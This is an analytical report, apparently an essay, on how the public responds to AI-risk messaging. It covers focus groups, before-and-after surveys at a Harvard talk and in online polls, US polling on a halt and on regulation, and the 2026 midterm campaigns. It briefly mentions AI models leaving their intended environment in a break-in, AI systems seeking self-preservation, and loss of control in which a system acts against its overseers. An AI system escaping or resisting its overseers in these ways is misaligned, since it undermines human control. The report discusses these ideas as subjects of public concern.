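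The focus groups, held in April 2026 with 48 people, clarify the difficulties with the long-term warning. One participant called the idea of losing control "scaremongering" and compared it to the fuss over the year 2000. Another said you could just "pull the plug out and it's gone". These participants were disputing the claim, which again looks more like disbelief than dread, although people can also invent arguments to avoid a frightening thought. The groups met three months before the Hugging Face break-in, which partly answers their objections. It shows that AI models left the place where people had put them, but not that anyone would have had trouble switching them off.

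The report warns people who want a halt that the majority for strong rules is a coalition whose more optimistic members will leave as soon as a campaign sounds like "stop AI". It also predicts that the most worried fifth of the public will move from wanting regulation to wanting a ban if protection never comes. Both predictions are plausible but untested, since none of the five messages asked for a halt.

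When the researchers asked people to explain AI to a friend, the most common images were brains and machines, and some people described monsters or fakes. Only 2.3% described a journey and almost nobody described a race, though politicians and executives use such language far more often. "Acceleration" and "stop the race" both draw on these metaphors, so neither camp's slogans start from the images people commonly use, although people can understand a metaphor they wouldn't choose themselves.

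### Where the studies agree

People in both countries responded more readily to harms they could picture than to a distant catastrophe. The Seismic ranking, the British dial tests and the first Engagious round all suggest this. Their agreement makes the finding somewhat more credible because their methods differ so much, but it would be stronger evidence if any of the researchers had been neutral on regulation.

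Events also seem to affect the public more than expert opinion does. Conservatives responded to the break-in but not to the executives' warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the pause letter of 2023, then rose in late August 2025 with the news coverage of Adam Raine's death. They acknowledge that search volume fluctuates with news coverage, but at least both the 2023 statements and Raine's death were in the news.

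Specific remedies helped wherever researchers tested them. Engagious found this among conservatives who disliked regulation in general. In Britain, all six groups raised their scores by 11 to 18 points during the twelve seconds when the regulator message described the power to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems. The gap between the highest and lowest groups shrank from 8.1 points to 2.7 in the same twelve seconds.

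The British researchers and Engagious give nearly the same advice, which is to start with something people already worry about and then use a real example to introduce the larger danger. Neither tried the reverse order on a comparable audience. The advice suits a campaign for testing and reporting rules better than one for a halt, which has to focus more on the danger people find hardest to believe.

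## Surveys taken before and after people hear the case for AI risk

Some researchers have measured whether hearing the case for AI risk changes people's beliefs, which dial tests don't show. They ask people how likely an AI catastrophe is, present the case for worrying and then ask again. An hour-long event at Harvard raised the average estimate by about 6 percentage points. Short written arguments raised it by about 1 point, and when the arguments came with counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them.

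### An hour at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which he and Eliezer Yudkowsky call for a worldwide halt. The talk lasted about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so may better understand what people value.

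*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of the audience, taken before and after the event. People estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

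The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because the median can jump a whole range when one person in the middle crosses a boundary. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, 6 gave a lower one and 54 didn't change. Such a lopsided split among those who changed would almost never happen by chance, so something about the evening raised people's answers.

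The change depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the argument. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
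| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The four groups had given similar estimates beforehand, so people new to the argument ended up more worried than those who knew it best. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have gained more from the counterarguments. But only two experts changed their estimates, and perhaps the rest had already heard all the arguments.

The pattern might also have arisen because the researchers asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People surprised by the talk might have raised their estimates and decided that they hadn't known much beforehand, which would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and everyone else.

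*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements about AI before and after a short reading, and their views barely shifted. Most of them didn't know the argument for AI risk well. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. So people's views can hold steady even when the argument is new to them, at least if they work in AI and get only a few minutes of reading. But only 87 people got past the reading, split between four texts, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

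The Harvard result is encouraging for campaigners about persuading newcomers, but it suggests that public lectures may not reach many of them, since only 16 of the 89 people surveyed had heard little or nothing about the argument before. Before the talk, 93% already agreed with the 2023 statement that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Afterward 96% did, and the share who agreed strongly had risen from 73% to 85%. The survey gives little guidance on what to demand, because nobody was asked whether AI development should stop. Everyone heard the same speaker, so it also can't show whether a talk about a good future would have moved them more or less.

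### Who gets the last word

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried a much shorter exercise in four small polls of the American public, with about 570 people in total (Grace and Young, 2024, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*). Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was and gave their estimate again.

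Of the 500 people in the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 points. If those who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so even this small rise might be due to chance.

In the first poll, by contrast, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them, though many of those who lowered theirs said they found the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young think this happened because each argument came with a list of counterarguments. One argument was that AI might give some people enough power to bring about a future that most others would consider catastrophic. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) lists two replies to it, that people's values may turn out to be fairly similar and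 that the same worry applies to anything that gives people power.

A split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The fall in estimates when counterarguments were included is therefore better established than the rise when they weren't, although it comes from far fewer people. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates rose overall. But they didn't randomly assign the two versions within one poll, so something else may have differed between the rounds.

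Kestin also raised counterarguments, yet the Harvard audience became more worried. The most likely reason is that Soares was there to answer them. In the AI Impacts poll, the counterarguments came last and nobody answered them. One reader suggested adding a reply to each, which might cancel the counterarguments' effect or even reverse it.

In a public debate in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. The audience began 67% to 33% in favour of the motion, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. By the end, the sceptics had gained 4% of the vote, Global Nerdy reports. This is weak evidence about the arguments themselves, because the four speakers differed in skill. Still, it suggests that the support campaigners gain at a friendly event may not last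 once people hear a good opponent.

Grace and Young also included a text that they introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Two of the ten real arguments did worse than this one at raising estimates, and people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. One reader objected that it may well be a compelling argument about music. Only about 45 people read each text in the main poll, so the order of the eleven is unreliable.

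The argument from expert opinion did worst. Respondents read that experts put substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", on human extinction. Before reading anything, respondents gave an average estimate of 24%, and half gave 11% or more, so those who trusted the experts would often have had to lower their estimates. Campaigners who quote a figure that experts find shocking may therefore reassure an audience that had guessed higher.

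### Asking whether concern has grown

*Effective AI Outreach*, by Wilson, reports a pilot in which a hundred Americans each read one of four texts: a summary of experts' worries, an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence, or a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. They spent about three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21% who were "much more concerned", and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. The story did best, but the differences between the texts were small enough to be due to chance.

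Wilson didn't measure anyone's concern beforehand. People answered one question at the end, about whether the reading had affected their concern, and could choose "less concerned", "no change" or one of three degrees of "more concerned".

Questions like this are common in political polling, but they are a poor way to measure changes in opinion. In *Asking About Attitude Change* (2021), Graham and Coppock told people about Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican legislator who had denied an accusation of sexual harassment. When asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support Cornish, while most Republicans said it made no difference. In a randomised experiment where only some people read about the accusation, reading about it had almost no measurable effect on Democrats, who presumably had little support to withdraw, but it lowered Republican support by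 about 2 points on a 7-point scale.

Graham and Coppock think many people who are asked how their view has changed answer by saying what their view is. A Democrat who says they are "less likely" to vote for a candidate may just mean "I wouldn't vote for him". In 12 of 20 comparisons, people's reports of their own change pointed in the opposite direction to the experimental result. The paper's later *Errata* does not change that figure.

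The same thing can happen with worry. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* describes a test about a new COVID variant. When the company asked people directly, 39% said the variant had made them more concerned about COVID. When it asked others how concerned they were and how concerned they would have been without the variant, only 17% rated their actual concern higher.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose ten people rate their worry about AI from 0 to 10, read an article, and then rate their worry again. They also say whether the article made them more concerned.

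| Invented readers | Worry before | Worry after | "Are you more concerned?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five who already worried a lot | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Two who worried somewhat | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| One newcomer | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| One sceptic | 2 | 2 | No |
| One reader whom the article annoyed | 3 | 2 | No |

Eight of the ten say they are more concerned, but average worry has risen only from 5.9 to 6.0. The first five say so because they already worry about AI, and the next two may be saying it to be polite. The survey can't show whether Wilson's 79% came from a group like this one or from a group that really changed its mind.

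The bias may be smaller for AI than for party politics. In Graham and Coppock's experiments, people reported less change if they could first state their overall opinion. This made a clear difference among Democrats and Republicans but hardly any among independents, perhaps because independents had less of an opinion they wanted to express. Many people have no firm opinion about AI catastrophe either. Some of Wilson's readers very likely did become more worried, but 79% is a poor guide to how many.

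### Why the results differ

Wilson's figure of 79% is probably higher than the others mostly because of how people were asked. At Harvard, where people gave an estimate twice, 33% raised it after an hour. In the main AI Impacts poll, 20% did. Three minutes of reading is unlikely to have actually changed the views of 79% of the people in Wilson.

People's wish to please the researcher must have contributed too. Twenty of Wilson's hundred participants were friends and family, whom Wilson thanks for putting up with months of talk about AI risks. The Harvard audience had just spent an hour with an author who wanted them to worry, and then answered the same questions again. Anonymity reduces the pressure to please but doesn't remove it. Still, 61% of the Harvard audience didn't change their answer, so the pressure can't have been overwhelming.

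The audiences were also very different. People who spend an evening at a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unlikely to be typical, and their average estimate beforehand was about twice that of the AI Impacts respondents. They presumably listened more carefully than people filling in an online survey. Some may have left before the second survey because they were unimpressed. If the 40 people who answered only the first survey hadn't changed their minds, the average rise would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

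The evidence is mixed on whether length of exposure explains the difference. In Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, published in March 2023, 500 American and Dutch people each saw a single news article or video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. That shift is slightly larger than the Harvard audience's after an hour, and videos were more effective than articles. People may have been easier to persuade in early 2023 because the argument was less familiar, and a journalist's report is probably more persuasive than a bare list of premises.

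The group's other headline figure, that 40% of participants became more aware of the danger, is less reliable. The group counted participants as more aware if they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or mentioned it for the first time, but treated every move down as no effect. This method would have found rising awareness even if people had shuffled their lists at random.

None of these surveys had a control group that answered twice without hearing the case for AI risk. This matters less than it would if the two answers were months apart, because the news rarely changes much in an hour. But people may revise an estimate just because they have thought about it for longer, or because they can't remember their first answer. Grace and Young found that answers moved more, both up and down, when people used a slider, on which it is hard to pick the same number twice.

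Organisers of a talk could address some of this with little effort by asking a random half of the audience for their estimates on the way in and the other half on the way out, so that nobody sees the question twice. But estimates differ far more between people than one person's estimate changes in an hour, which makes a change harder to detect. If individual estimates typically lie about 28 points from the average, an audience of 180 would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 12 points, nearly twice what Kestin and Soares measured. Organisers would need to combine about four such events to have the same chance of detecting a rise of 6 points.

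All the surveys here measured people's views within minutes of the message, so organisers should survey them again a few months later, ideally under the name of someone who wasn't on stage.

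## Polls, elections and campaigns

By late 2026, most Americans distrusted AI and wanted rules for it. It is less clear how many would support a halt, because support varies with the other options a poll offers. Candidates who attacked the technology industry did very well in the November congressional elections, but most were Democrats, and their party did very well too, so it is hard to attribute their success to any message.

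### How many people want a halt

On June 10 and 11, 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about several possible limits on AI. Three of the questions were about something like a halt.

| Proposal | Alternative | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | Disagreeing | 82% | 8% |
| No systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
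| No systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

The institute calls the proposal in the last two rows a ban, but it is temporary, so PauseAI would probably call it a pause. Support was 42 points lower when the alternative was compulsory standards instead of no regulation. At most about a third of the people who preferred the proposal to no regulation can also have preferred it to standards. The institute concludes that most of them were rejecting an unregulated industry, which seems right.

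However, the question favored standards by describing them as guardrails that would keep AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control. Voters who believe standards can do this have little reason to support a halt. Campaigners for a halt would have to persuade them both that AI is dangerous and that standards will fail.

The 82% figure probably overstates support for a halt, because people tend to agree with survey statements and this one mentioned no drawbacks. The same is true of the poll's most quotable result, that 86% want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, with 6% against. The question didn't specify how the switch would work, which could be by cutting the power to a data centre, withdrawing access to a model or controlling the chips. Some of the 86% may think such a switch already exists, as one person in the British focus groups did.

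Support for ordinary regulation varied less. Across eight questions about federal oversight, it ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards rather than no regulation. Voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Only 16% would bar states from regulating AI.

The institute recruited its sample from online panels that people choose to join, then weighted the answers to match the electorate. Its margin of error is 4.2 points, about what a simple random sample of 545 people would give. That margin doesn't account for the possibility that panel members think differently about technology from other voters, but a modest bias would hardly matter when one side leads by 78 to 8.

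Pollsters with less of a stake in AI policy also find that the public is gloomy about AI. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that most adults think AI is developing too fast. In an NBC News poll that Transformer cited in April 2026, AI had a lower net rating (positive views minus negative ones) than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that 26% of voters feel positive about AI and 46% feel negative, and that only 10% of Americans are more excited than concerned. When the AI Policy Institute asked a similar question, 18% were more excited about AI's growth and 56% were more concerned about its risks.

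### Agreement without priority

None of these figures show how much AI matters to people compared with other issues. The institute found that 74% of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue, but someone can expect this without caring much about AI.

An exit poll, which questions people who have just voted, comes closer to measuring salience. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters told NBC that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that even more voters cited other factors, including government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. Many voters must therefore have named several major factors. The question also combined AI with data centres, so it counted people angry about their electricity bills together with people afraid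 of superintelligence.

The day after the vote, Shakeel Hashim of Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim also reported that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly while pro-safety ones had "won big". Both can be true, because a group can back many winners without being the reason they won.

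### Who spent the money

Most of the money came from super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which received $40 million from Anthropic, wants binding rules for the most advanced models and supports candidates from both parties. Two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attack candidates they see as friendly to the industry.

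By Gage's figures, the industry side had spent $27.9 million by November 6, and the pro-safety groups, which were asking for rules, had spent $44.4 million. Much of the pro-safety groups' money came from an AI company.

Little of this spending went to races that could have tested a message. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises a late-October analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two big networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, in which parties choose their candidates.

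The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). He finished second in the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. His loss therefore hardly shows that voters rejected his cause, even if an industry group can claim to have beaten him.

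Groups can also inflate their success rates by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which claimed to have backed winners in about 92% of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

### What the advertisements said

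The campaigns relied mainly on anger over money and influence. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns for rules on technology companies, found advertisements about "tech accountability" from 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns, across 136 races for Congress and state governor. The most common themes in its report *The AI Election* (2026) are the cost of living and corruption. For example, Mary Peltola, a Democrat in Alaska, blamed data centres for rising bills, and candidates elsewhere linked their opponents to donations from technology billionaires.

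Some candidates warned of AI's dangers, talked about protecting children or called for a pause on data centres. It is hard to know how many mentioned extinction, because the group searched for phrases such as "data center", "big tech" and "kids online", and could have missed an advertisement about superintelligence that used none of them.

Tomorrow Together chose a more technical grievance, spending $4 million to attack four House Republicans for voting in 2025 for a budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. Polls that the group commissioned in the four districts found that voters were more worried about attempts to block state laws than about data centres, according to *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026). *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group spent another $2.5 million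 against the Republican senators Jon Husted in Ohio and Roger Marshall in Kansas.

Gage summarises the belief of the industry network Leading the Future as "AI means abundance", but the network's largest reported effort in a single race was its attempt to defeat Bores. Bores argued that Democrats lacked a good AI message because nobody had set out a clear vision, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. Nobody seems to have published a count of the advertisements by tone, but in the available descriptions, attacks far outnumber visions of a good future.

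Tech Oversight argues that so many campaigns would not have bought these ads unless their own research had shown that the ads worked. Campaigns do poll before spending heavily, so the purchases are reasonable evidence that the theme tested well. But campaigns also copy one another, and their pollsters test whether an attack hurts the opponent, not whether it builds support for an AI safety law.

### Thirteen candidates sorted by party

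The results look very different when sorted by party. Gage leaves out safe seats that Leading the Future backed and names thirteen general-election candidates supported by the two big networks.

| Backed by | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Public First (pro-safety) | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Leading the Future (industry) | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, so the results mostly followed party. Thirteen candidates in twelve races are too few to rule out some effect of their positions on AI. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who was supported by the industry network, beat the Republican, Scott Singer, who was supported by the pro-safety network.

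Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a Republican whom Public First supported, is the exception in the table. His opponents ran an advertisement attacking him for backing tax giveaways to Meta, but he won.

Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance have the most impressive record, since all ten candidates they opposed in the general election lost. Gage warns that most of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. If a Republican had won a district by 6 points last time and the national swing moved the margin 10 points toward the Democrats, the Democrat would win by 4. The groups would count that race as a victory whether their advertising had added a point to the lead or taken one away.

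Ten defeats in a row are also less surprising than they sound. If each target had a 90% chance of losing anyway and the results were independent, all ten would lose about 35% of the time. The figure would be higher in a national swing, because results move together. A swing toward the Democrats can't explain every defeat, since one of the ten, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat.

Sherrod Brown's win over Husted in the Ohio Senate race has many possible explanations. Tomorrow Together had attacked Husted over AI, but Brown was also a well-known former senator running in an excellent year for his party, and the cryptocurrency industry had spent $64 million to stop him. In his victory speech he said, "I do not work for data centers" (Hendrix, 2026, *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*). The line may have won him votes, but he might equally have used it because his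 voters already agreed with it.

Comparing close races with and without such advertisements would not help much, because so few lack them. Tech Oversight found them in 86% of Senate races rated toss-ups and in every toss-up race for governor. Curi called the Tomorrow Together campaign a "key test" of voters' anxiety about AI, but a real test would have required withholding the advertisements from some randomly chosen voters.

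### Data centres on the ballot

The clearest votes on an AI-related demand were on 41 local measures about data centres. Voters went against the industry on all except one, in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures varied a good deal. According to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), Edgewater, Florida, added a ban on data centres to its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, imposed financial and operating conditions on large companies seeking tax breaks.

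These results show that Americans will vote to stop something connected with AI. They are weaker evidence that Americans would support a halt to superintelligence. Residents who reject a local data centre avoid the noise and construction, and they can still use chatbots that run elsewhere. Ballot measures also usually offer only a yes or a no. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the majority for a local ban disappeared when voters could choose a data centre with safety rules instead.

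The measures may still slow AI down. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs has warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data-centre capacity. If that is right, people worried about their electricity bills may have done more to delay the next generation of models than the 2023 pause letter did. However, companies could build in other states or abroad instead.

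### Joining the popular anger

Some safety advocates want to build on this anger instead of choosing between hopeful visions and warnings of extinction. Celia Ford argues for this in the Transformer essay *The AI safety movement needs normies*, using "normies" to mean people outside the movement's small world. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Ford thinks a movement this narrow can't put enough pressure on companies or governments, and that it should campaign alongside people who are angry about AI's effects on jobs and children, surveillance, data centres and the power of AI companies.

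John Sherman, who runs a group that explains AI risk to the public, calls these subjects "side roads" to the destination. He imagines a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at work, a data centre is going up behind the school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. Any of these concerns gives them a reason to join a campaign today, even if they haven't accepted an argument about superintelligence.

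Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI and that organised groups will shape the law. He says safety advocates need allies among workers, customers and voters because they have less money and influence than the industry. He also thinks that everyday complaints about AI and the danger of extinction have the same cause, a few investors and executives whom nobody holds to account.

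That last claim is the weakest part of the case. One reader of Transformer objected that losing control of AI means a system acts against its overseers, whoever they are. Even if a country broke up its AI companies, taxed their owners and protected every job, a smaller company could still build a system that nobody could control.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a movement about everything, or "omnicause", would lose its proper focus. Demands that draw a crowd, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy, and legislators who grant them might feel they have dealt with AI. He thinks the movement's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could damage both.

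The grievance over state laws partly avoids this problem. Voters who defend their state's freedom to protect children from chatbots also protect state laws on the most advanced models, such as the RAISE Act. Campaigners could look for other grievances whose remedy also reduces the larger danger. Compulsory reporting of AI accidents might do this, whereas lower electricity bills would not.

Anger at companies also depends on what campaigners call them. Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, cites November 2025 polling by the Democratic analyst David Shor in which seven of the largest US technology companies had an average net favourability of +34, but "Big Tech" as a category scored −2. Saunders also describes a report by Dave Vorland of the Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry coalition, which argues that attacks on the industry drive working-class voters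 and young men away from the Democrats. The midterm results make that harder to believe, although a strong enough national swing could have hidden such a loss.

### One party's cause

A more practical objection is that joining this anger could tie AI safety to the Democrats. Another Transformer reader warned that such a campaign would become one more left-wing cause, and that a purely left-wing movement would not influence a right-wing administration.

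In June 2026, ordinary voters in both parties largely agreed. The AI Policy Institute found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans favoured an off switch, and that 82% and 77% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. Republicans supported export controls and national-security testing more than Democrats did. Advertising about data centres was also split almost evenly between the parties. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that from January to August, more than $22 million of it supported Republicans and more than $21 million supported Democrats, and both sides made much the same complaints.

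By the autumn, politicians had begun to divide by party over AI. Tech Oversight's ratio of more than four Democratic campaigns to each Republican one covers July to October. It counts campaigns instead of dollars and includes other complaints about technology, so some of the contrast with NPR's figures comes from the method. But Tomorrow Together's polls point in the same direction. AP-NORC had earlier found Americans unsure which party to trust on AI. In Tomorrow Together's polls of the four swing districts, voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans, by 7 to 10 points, to hold AI executives accountable. A Democratic group paid for those polls, and the four districts don't represent the whole country.

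The reader's answer was to appeal to the populist right in its own terms, for instance by warning of a country where people live on government payments and can't improve their lives through work. He pointed to the Trump supporters who had helped to resist Republican senator Mike Lee's plan to sell public land. The votes on data centres suggest such an alliance is possible, since almost 20 of the 41 measures were in Ohio, and Gage describes left-wing and pro-Trump populists as on the same side of that fight.

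Public First tried something similar with money, and four of the five Republicans in the table lost. In a year this bad for the party, their losses are little evidence that Republican voters dislike AI safety. But they leave the movement with fewer Republican allies in Congress, and it still needs some. The day after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 of the 100 senators. Even then, a bill would need four Republican votes to get past a filibuster, and then Trump's signature.
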